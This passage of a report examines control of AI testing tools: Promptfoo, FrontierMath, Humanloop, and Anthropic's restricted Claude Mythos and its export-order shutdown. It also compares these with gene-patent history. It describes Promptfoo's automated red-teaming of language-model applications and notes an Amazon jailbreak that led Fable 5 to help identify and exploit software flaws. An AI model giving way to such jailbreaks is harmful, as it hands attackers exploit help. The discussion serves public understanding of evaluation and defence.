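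The legal form made little difference to customers. Humanloop (2025) stopped billing on July 30 and closed the platform on September 8, making all data on it permanently inaccessible. Customers could export their data before the closure, and those with annual subscriptions could expect partial refunds. Clients had some warning in July, but Humanloop gave public notice only on August 13, 26 days before the closure, compared with the 92 days that Neptune's users had.

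In one respect, the hiring was worse for the public than the purchase. Neptune's software remained in use at one company, whereas Humanloop's platform closed to everybody and Anthropic did not acquire it. But Humanloop was a small company that had raised less than $8 million in five years, and it might have closed anyway. It is hard to say how much of the loss was due to Anthropic without knowing Humanloop's finances.

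### Promptfoo stayed open

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models. It runs ordinary tests, such as checking whether an answer contains the right fact, and also does red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The user describes the application's purpose, and Promptfoo generates attacks suited to that purpose, sends them to the application and has a language model judge whether each one worked. For example, it might try to get a homework-tutoring application to give political opinions.

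OpenAI announced on March 9, 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which had 23 employees. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported more than 350,000 developer users, 130,000 of them active each month. OpenAI (2026) planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. The founders also promised to keep supporting models from many providers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* called the commitment on licensing "the line to watch" and noted that Promptfoo listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

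So far OpenAI has kept these promises. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new release on October 25 and code changes as recently as November 9, the day of the check.

| | Before the purchase | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Free red-teaming limit | 10,000 requests a month | 10,000 requests a month |
| Models from other developers | supported | supported |
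| Red-teaming tests that run only on Promptfoo's servers | yes, including tests for bias and harmful content | yes, including tests for bias and harmful content |

Promptfoo has continued to update its support for rival models since the purchase. Cankurt (2026), in *Promptfoo*, lists support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest updates, and Promptfoo's documentation from October 2026 uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its example of a model that can grade results.

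OpenAI did not introduce the limits in the table, which are less generous than "open source" suggests. Under a September 2025 version of its *Open Source Limits*, Promptfoo already counted every request to the tested system, including each turn of a conversation, and blocked new scans once a user exceeded 10,000 requests in a month. A scan of 500 conversations with ten turns each uses 5,000 requests, so a free user could run two a month. The limit applies even to users who run all the models on their own computers, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, from January 2026.

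The MIT licence allows anyone to copy the code, remove the counter and publish the result, but they cannot copy the part that runs on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the tests that need those servers, including those for harmful content, bias and medical or financial advice, as well as some for security faults. Several attack methods that work over a whole conversation also need the servers. The list is longer than the one from January, but the older list had a catch-all category, so the difference does not show that OpenAI moved more tests to the servers.

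OpenAI now owns Promptfoo's servers, which may receive the prompts sent to the tested system, its replies and the grading criteria unless the user sets up another way to grade results. A rival developer that tested an unreleased model this way would be sending examples of the model's failures to a competitor's subsidiary. With the free version, the rival can avoid this by choosing its own grading model and leaving out the tests that need the servers. To use all of Promptfoo privately, it would have to pay for a version that runs entirely inside its own network.

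OpenAI also closed its own competing product, Evals, and sent the users to Promptfoo, which people who worry about such purchases would probably not have predicted. OpenAI's *Working with evals* gives October 31, 2026 as the date the platform became read-only for existing users, and November 30 as the date it shut down.

In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild each test by hand and advises users to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, partly because the two systems may score similar answers differently. In the thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer could not find a button to export the tests automatically. In *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, Gonzales (2026) warns that a company's automated release process might keep approving new versions after the tests behind it have stopped running.

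Still, people who complete the move gain more control over their tests, which used to be on OpenAI's platform and are now in files they can keep, copy and run against any company's models. But OpenAI used to compete with Promptfoo and now owns it, so users have one fewer independent supplier.

### Owning the questions in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. It tests ability rather than safety, but developers and governments use measurements of ability to decide which precautions a model needs. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems secret, so readers could easily assume that no developer had seen them.

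OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and owns all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it gets only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on the full set and publish the results, but it may not share the questions with anyone else without OpenAI's written agreement.

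The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, with a FrontierMath score among the headline results. Epoch then named its sponsor, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions until January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had complained.

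Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI accepts the blame, since its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. These promises don't change who owns the existing problems.

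OpenAI could run most of FrontierMath privately whenever it wanted, compare versions of a model on it and study the solutions, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch to test their models. Outsiders had never had the questions, so they lost equal treatment rather than access. The public still benefited from an independent tester with the right to publish unfavourable results about its own sponsor.

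That right mattered in the case of o3. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25 per cent, but Epoch got about 10 per cent when it tested the version released in April 2025. The gap has ordinary explanations. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed that earlier model more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the solutions. Epoch staff said OpenAI had agreed not to do so, but the agreement was only verbal and outsiders had no way to check it.

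The holdout set offers a partial check. If a model had learned the other 250 solutions, it should do noticeably worse on the 50 that OpenAI never received. But with only 50 problems, a model that solves about a quarter of them has a typical error due to chance of around 6 percentage points, compared with 3 on the rest. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before a statistician would normally rule out chance. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed. So could an advantage from choosing the model version that did best on the test, because that might raise both scores.

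OpenAI's privileged access has also become less valuable. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent when it opened in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version by September 2026, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Once the best models solve nearly everything, a developer gains little from seeing the answers early. This is not very reassuring, because the scores that influenced opinion about o3 came out at the start of that period, when the public knew least about the contract.

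### What users could turn to instead

Losing a tool is much less harmful if users can switch to another one, as Neptune's users could. During the three months before the shutdown, the company published instructions for moving to six other services, including Comet, ZenML and Lightning AI, and explained how to load old records into a seventh, Weights & Biases. Weights & Biases also advertised to Humanloop's customers, in *Anthropic acquires Humanloop*. The advertisement is good evidence that they had an alternative, though it can't be relied on to judge that alternative's quality.

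Langfuse, which makes a competing product, has a guide for moving ordinary tests from Promptfoo, but it has no equivalent of Promptfoo's red teaming. Users who need that would have to use another tool. Agent Security Index lists nine other open-source tools, including the attack scanner garak and PyRIT, which lets security teams write their own attacks in Python.

At least four of the ten tools belong to companies that also build AI models. These are Promptfoo, Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and a tool maintained by the Chinese company Tencent. Tools without this conflict of interest include Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. By November 2026, two of the ten had gone at least nine months without a change to their code, so some of the substitutes are weaker than the length of the list suggests.

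Companies have continued to buy evaluation firms since the Promptfoo deal. Anaconda, which distributes data analysis software, announced the purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed when the index was last updated. Another security company, Zscaler, had announced its purchase of SPLX a year earlier. Enkrypt AI, Dreadnode and SPLX are three of the six commercial red-teaming platforms on the list.

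None of these buyers competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable models, so they have less reason to favour one model over another or to refuse to test a particular developer's models. But a company that sells protection against attacks benefits when a test finds many weaknesses, which might make its tests too alarming. For a customer worried about hidden dangers, an overly alarming test is probably safer than an overly reassuring one.

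### A conflict of interest without proof of bias

Nobody appears to have shown that Promptfoo has favoured OpenAI's models since the purchase. In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis for investors, Sacra expects the main problem to be keeping the trust of buyers who use models from several companies, since the tool still works with all of them. This is an opinion about future sales, not a finding about test results. But it does identify a harm that can occur without misconduct, since doubts about the owner make even an accurate score less useful to a customer.

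Some kinds of bias in Promptfoo would be easier to find than others. If someone changed the public code to grade OpenAI's models more leniently, any programmer could see the change. A poor choice of grading model is also fairly easy to detect, because users can grade the same replies with another company's model and compare. The attacks that Promptfoo's servers generate are harder to check, because outsiders can see the attacks but not how they are selected or whether the selection depends on the target. A tester could run Promptfoo many times on the same application with different models behind it, then compare the resulting ranking of the models with one from garak or PyRIT.

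OpenAI could also gain an advantage without biasing the tool. It can take the attacks that Promptfoo's servers produce and train its models to resist them before customers see the attacks. Its models would then score better in an unbiased test, though they might be no better at resisting other attacks. Competitors can train against anything in the public code, so OpenAI's advantage is limited to what stays on the servers.

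The FrontierMath case is a little more serious because OpenAI had an actual advantage over its competitors while the public did not know about it. The evidence establishes privileged access and late disclosure, but it would be unfair to treat these as proof of a false result. Waiting for such proof before objecting would still be unwise, because the arrangement that creates the conflict of interest also makes it difficult for outsiders to collect evidence. Contracts that give a neutral organisation ownership of the questions would avoid much of the problem.

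### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

The more general fear is that large companies buy small ones to stop their work. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined more than 16,000 drug projects started by over 4,000 companies to find out whether established drug companies sometimes buy a promising project so that it never competes with a drug they already sell.

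Drug projects often fail, and any takeover can disrupt research, so a project stopping after a purchase doesn't prove that the buyer killed it. The economists therefore compared buyers that already had a drug for the same type of disease, working by the same mechanism, with buyers that did not. Ordinary failure and disruption should affect projects in both groups, but only a buyer with an overlapping drug has a reason to kill the project.

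Projects bought by companies with an overlapping drug were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in development. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced few competitors or its own patent had many years left, which is when a new rival would cost it most. If killer acquisitions always end the project and other overlapping purchases proceed at the normal rate, then about 23.4 per cent of overlapping purchases are killer acquisitions. A little under a quarter of all purchases overlapped, so killer acquisitions make up 5.3 per cent of the total. A different assumption about the normal rate gives 7.4 per cent. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify American competition authorities, which might otherwise have blocked some of them.

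None of the AI cases closely fits the pattern of a killer acquisition. OpenAI wanted Neptune's software for its own researchers and continued to use it. Anthropic hired Humanloop's whole leadership but did not acquire its product, although such hiring can have a similar effect. The Promptfoo acquisition was close to the reverse, since OpenAI shut down its own overlapping product. The FrontierMath case did not involve buying a company.

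Three deals are far too few to rule out the danger, however. If 7.4 per cent of purchases in AI testing were killer acquisitions, as in the higher estimate for drugs, there would still be a 79 per cent chance of finding none among three. There is also reason to expect a different rate in AI testing, because killing a testing tool is less profitable than killing a drug. A drug patent can prevent anyone else from making the same drug for years, while programmers can often write a replacement for a testing tool in months, and anyone may continue an open-source tool from its last public version.

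Neptune's case is closer to what economists call input foreclosure, in which a company buys a supplier and stops it from serving others, possibly including the buyer's competitors. The buyer wants to use the product, so counting abandoned projects, as the drug study did, would miss the harm. Input foreclosure seems the more likely danger for AI testing tools because developers need good tests for their own work and earn most of their money from models. The amount of harm depends on what the tool contains. Neptune's customers could move to a similar service within three months, but a secret question set with years of comparable scores, or an attack system trained on thousands of real failures, would take much longer to replace.

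## Restricted access to a defensive AI model: Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is an AI model from Anthropic that finds flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Since its launch in April 2026, only users approved by Anthropic have had access. Defenders use Mythos much as testers use Petri, to find problems before anyone gets hurt, though it is not strictly an assurance tool because it tests software in general and not just AI systems. It is the hardest case for public access because attackers can use any flaw that defenders can repair. It was also harder to replace than Neptune, since no public model could do its most difficult work.

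### Why Anthropic restricted it

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

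Anthropic feared that attackers with such a model would find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. It had no safeguards that could reliably block attacks, and in June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It therefore restricted access to give defenders a head start. As Willison (2026), an independent software developer, summarised the company's position, the software industry needed time to prepare.

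Anthropic did the screening itself, but suggested at the launch that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model through Anthropic's service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud to scan both their own code and open-source code. The launch partners included at least one competitor, Google, which develops its own models, but did not include OpenAI.

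Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Of that $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits pay for Anthropic's own product, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value. The donations mattered more than the credits to maintainers, the people who look after open-source code, because they needed money and time to fix the flaws the model found. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

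On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not list them or explain how an applicant could challenge a refusal.

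The programme still included only about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

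Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws, but only 62.4 per cent to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, so this figure alone is a poor guide to how many flaws would eventually get fixed.

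The gap remained in the autumn. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares critics' figures with Anthropic's public dashboard as it stood on November 2:

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

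VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the last number with the first and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in the argument. The comparison is also unfair, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. It would be fairer to compare the 629 fixes with the 5,087 reports, which gives a rate of about 12 per cent. That is still low after seven months, although many of the reports were more recent.

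The dashboard leaves out what partners found in their own products. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher. But the survey figure counts flaws found rather than repaired, and in October Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

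Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Having staff who can repair flaws may therefore matter more than having the best model to find them.

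### The people outside

Many open-source maintainers received reports from Mythos but had neither access to the model nor enough people to handle the reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Cornelißen describes what happened to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. After hours of checking, only one of five supposedly confirmed flaws remained, and it was of low severity. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

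Anthropic first responded by working through the Linux Foundation, which had access as a launch partner, and by letting individual maintainers apply through a separate open-source programme. In October it added a free scanning service. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the service, which regularly scans participating projects with Anthropic's strongest models. Maintainers get the results but don't control the tool, and VulnCheck complains that they also have to check the results themselves.

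Maintainers also have less time to fix flaws before Anthropic makes them public. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the normal wait from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter wait makes sense if attackers can now find the same flaws quickly, but it is hard on a volunteer who already has too many reports.

European authorities had a different problem, because all 11 outside launch partners were American, although hospitals, banks and governments across Europe depend on their software. The UK AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos Preview's abilities, but such testing does not itself defend a country's systems. Ten days before the US government intervened, the June expansion partly addressed the problem by adding members in more countries and a place for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

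### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

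The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) reported that the order used export controls and applied to foreigners both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export".

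Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also have to control automated systems that pass requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could use those systems to reach the model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. They used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that one narrow jailbreak was not a good reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic accepted that governments should be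 able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. These results deserve some suspicion because Anthropic was testing a complaint against its own product. But if they are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they could not already get elsewhere. It is also unclear why a jailbreak of Fable 5 justified withdrawing Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had approved specifically to work with fewer safeguards. The government may have had reasons that it did not publish.

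The order cut off Glasswing partners in allied countries from Mythos 5 without notice. They may still have had access to the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, though it did not name Mythos Preview.

### How access returned

Americans were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The department's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

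Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the export restrictions on both models. A licence was "no longer required", according to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 under what Bove called a fragile truce (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

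Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether a real but narrow jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

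Although the licence requirement had ended for both models, Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations on July 1. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners, so the government still seems to have influenced who could use the model after its formal order ended. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would take part.

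*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, says that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some vetted American organisations until Anthropic expanded access on October 6. If that is correct, an order that officially lasted 18 days kept the newest Mythos models from defenders elsewhere for nearly four months.

### Who can use Mythos now

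Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most security work and that approved users get weaker blocks. The programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software and similar work | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
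| Red Team | The above, plus authorised attacks to test a system's security | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available through this programme and a similar one for life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) adds that approved American public bodies can use it in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

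Prices for Mythos have fallen by about two-thirds since the first version, to $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model writes. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days to look for misuse, as it does for Fable 5. This could worry defenders whose requests describe unrepaired flaws. Some security customers who already had an exemption can keep it for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic plans a system that would store the monitored data on the customer's side.

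Access is much broader than in April, and maintainers can now apply directly. But Anthropic still makes the decisions, with the US government involved at the top tier. The independent body that Anthropic suggested at the launch does not run the programme.

### Dependence on a hosted tool

Mythos is a hosted tool, so the model runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and users send their requests there. If the owner stops accepting requests, nobody can use the tool, even if they have followed the rules. The owner's government can also cut off all users by giving an order to that one company. Neptune's customers had three months to move their work elsewhere, but customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no notice.

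A government can order a publisher to stop distributing downloadable software, but people who already have copies can usually keep running them, even if doing so becomes illegal. They may lose updates and technical support, which matters for a security tool.

The same central control also lets Anthropic watch for misuse, cut off an attacker and improve its safeguards for every user at once, as it did after Amazon's report. Nobody could have done these things reliably if Mythos had been a free download. Allied defenders lost access through the same control that would let Anthropic recall a dangerous model, so ending their dependence entirely would also remove a safety measure.

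Defenders can reduce the damage from a shutdown by saving results and test records on their own machines and keeping a second model ready. Anthropic's tests suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could have replaced Fable 5 for routine work, but not Mythos 5 for the most difficult searches. A second American supplier is only a partial solution for defenders abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

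With better planning, Anthropic could also have verified nationality and kept serving Americans, though this would not have helped the allies. A foreign hospital or water company needs some assurance that if a sudden order cuts off its access, it will have a working alternative, or at least enough time to finish urgent repairs.

### What immediate release might have cost

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, all defenders could have used it, but so could all attackers. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted. Attackers could have begun searching the same operating systems and browsers while most of the flaws were still unfixed.

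Finding thousands of flaws during a head start does little to protect a system unless its maintainers can fix them in time. Suppose a system has five serious flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each has the same, independent chance of being fixed during the delay. If that chance is 14 per cent, which was the early repair rate for Anthropic's serious open-source reports, the chance that all five get fixed is about 1 in 19,000. If it is 90 per cent, the chance that all five get fixed is 59 per cent. Real flaws differ in how easily attackers can find and use them, so even a few repairs can help.

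Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the number would also be low if the restriction had worked. Attackers did not have Mythos, and defenders had a chance to fix many of the flaws before the details became public.

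The advantage of secrecy also seems to have shrunk over time. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and more than 1,600 in early November. It interprets the duplicates as flaws that others found while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Some of the increase could come from better record-keeping, but if VulnCheck is mostly right, withholding Mythos from other defenders no longer kept many of these flaws secret.

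The restriction was probably right in April, when the safeguards were inadequate and an open release could have done serious, irreversible damage. The public waited only nine weeks for a version with safeguards. The case for keeping other defenders out weakened each month, and six months was a long time for a qualified security team to wait before it could apply for a Mythos model. Admitting more vetted defenders by the summer, including those in allied countries, and spending more on repairs would have kept most of the protection with less harm to those excluded.

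## Patents, secrecy and safety technology before AI

A company that runs a tool on its own computers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, can keep people out by refusing their requests. The owners of most earlier safety technologies could not do this, so they needed either a legal right or a secret to keep control. Any carmaker could buy a rival's car and copy the seat belt, and any competent laboratory could test a gene once scientists had published its sequence.

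A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. In return, the owner has to publish how it works. A trade secret needs no application and never expires, but it doesn't protect against people who work out the same thing themselves. Classification, which governments use for military and intelligence secrets, binds the people who have access to the secret, but an outsider who makes the same discovery is usually free to publish it.

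| Technology | Who controlled it | How | Who went without | What ended or weakened the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA cancer-gene tests | Myriad Genetics | Patents and a secret database | Rival laboratories, and patients who wanted a second opinion | A Supreme Court ruling, then data that rivals pooled |
| Table-saw brake | SawStop | Patents | Most people who bought other makers' saws | Gradual expiry of the patents |
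| Three-point seat belt | Volvo | A patent it chose not to enforce | Nobody, as far as the patent was concerned | Volvo's own decision |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, a British intelligence agency | Classification | Everyone without access to the secret | Independent rediscovery |

### Myriad's monopoly on a cancer test

Some inherited mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A positive test may lead her to have healthy breasts or ovaries removed, so she has good reason to want a second laboratory to confirm the result. For about 15 years, that confirmation was very hard to get in the United States.

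Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, helped discover both genes. It received its first patents on them in December 1997 and November 1998, according to *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls in Personalized Medicine*. The patents covered the isolated DNA and methods of looking for mutations in it. Levy (2013) reports in *Our Shared Code* that Myriad claimed rights to fragments as short as 15 DNA letters, and that one such claim covers more than 300,000 fragments on a single human chromosome.

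Myriad wrote to competitors demanding that they stop testing, and it settled lawsuits with two of them. In *After Myriad*, Cook-Deegan and Niehaus (2014) count nine laboratories that withdrew from the American market. Nobody challenged the patents for a decade. By the end of 2013, Myriad had performed over a million BRCA tests and earned more than $2.8 billion from them. It never managed to establish the same monopoly in any other country.

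Critics still cite the Myriad case as a warning. *Patents over ‘technologies’ related to how we treat, use, and modify the human body*, a 2025 bioethics article, blames the company's patents for high prices, unequal access and the lack of second opinions. The evidence for these claims is weaker than their popularity suggests.

In 2011, Congress told the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to study second opinions on genetic tests. USPTO's *Report on Confirmatory Genetic Diagnostic Test Activity* (2015) found the evidence sparse and often contradictory. Clinicians suggested that only 1 to 5 per cent of patients who take a genetic test need another to confirm it. If that applied to Myriad's million tests, 10,000 to 50,000 patients would have needed confirmation, many of them while deciding whether to have surgery. Myriad had licensed at least three university laboratories to perform one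 of its BRCA tests, and LabCorp to test for three mutations common among Ashkenazi Jews, but it is unclear whether many doctors knew about these alternatives.

The best evidence on prices comes from *Impact of gene patents and licensing practices on access to genetic testing* (Cook-Deegan, DeRienzo and colleagues, 2010). Robert Cook-Deegan, the health policy researcher who led the team, has criticised Myriad for keeping its data secret. The team compared BRCA testing with testing for two inherited conditions that cause colon cancer. The colon-cancer genes were also patented, but the patent owners, mostly nonprofit institutions, licensed the patents to several laboratories. Since longer genes take more work to read, the researchers divided each price by the number of DNA segments in the test.

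| Test | Myriad's price per segment | Nonprofit competitors' price per segment |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 and BRCA2 | $38.05 | No competitors in the US |
| Familial adenomatous polyposis (colon cancer) | $40.80 | $28.57 to $39.88 |
| Lynch syndrome (colon cancer) | $49.17 | $30.00 to $77.44 |

Myriad charged less per segment for the test it monopolised than for the two tests where it had competitors. The researchers concluded that any effect of the patents on price was too small to distinguish from noise. They found that Myriad clearly gained in volume, because every full BRCA test in the country went to its laboratory. They also could not rule out that Myriad's spending on advertising and education had led more women to get tested.

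The comparison may still have missed part of the effect. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024), in *Sorry you asked?*, explain that insurers at the time paid for genetic tests largely by the segment, at the same rate for every laboratory, and that Myriad's early price helped set the level that others followed. If competitors copied a monopolist's price, comparing Myriad with them would make that price look normal.

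The price trend is also less favourable to Myriad. Its full BRCA test cost $2,400 in 1998 and about $4,100 by 2013. An add-on that made the test more thorough accounts for $700 of the increase. But the cost of sequencing a human genome fell 10,000-fold between 2006 and 2015. Interpreting the results did not get much cheaper, but one would still expect competition to have passed some of the savings on to patients. Competition had only a modest effect on price when it first arrived. Ambry Genetics charged $500 for the three-mutation Ashkenazi test, compared with Myriad's $575.

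Myriad's test also had a gap that a competitor might have filled sooner. In 2006, outside researchers found large rearrangements in the BRCA genes that Myriad's method did not detect. They estimated that as many as 12 per cent of patients with breast cancer or a severe family history who had tested negative might carry one. Wendy Chung, a geneticist, told Congress that the delay in testing for these rearrangements would never have occurred in a competitive market. Myriad replied that since 2002 it had tested for the rearrangements behind about a third of the missed cases, and that it was already working on the rest when the study came out. It launched a fuller test later in 2006. Both accounts could be true. Outside researchers did find the gap, but until Myriad launched the fuller test, patients who had been falsely reassured had no other American laboratory to go to.

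### Whether the patents held back research

Surveys suggest that gene patents discouraged some laboratories from offering genetic tests. The USPTO cites one in which 53 per cent of laboratory directors said they had decided against developing or performing a test because of a patent. But respondents who object to patents may be quicker to blame them, and a test that one laboratory avoids may be available from another.

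Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had been more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. After accounting for this difference, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

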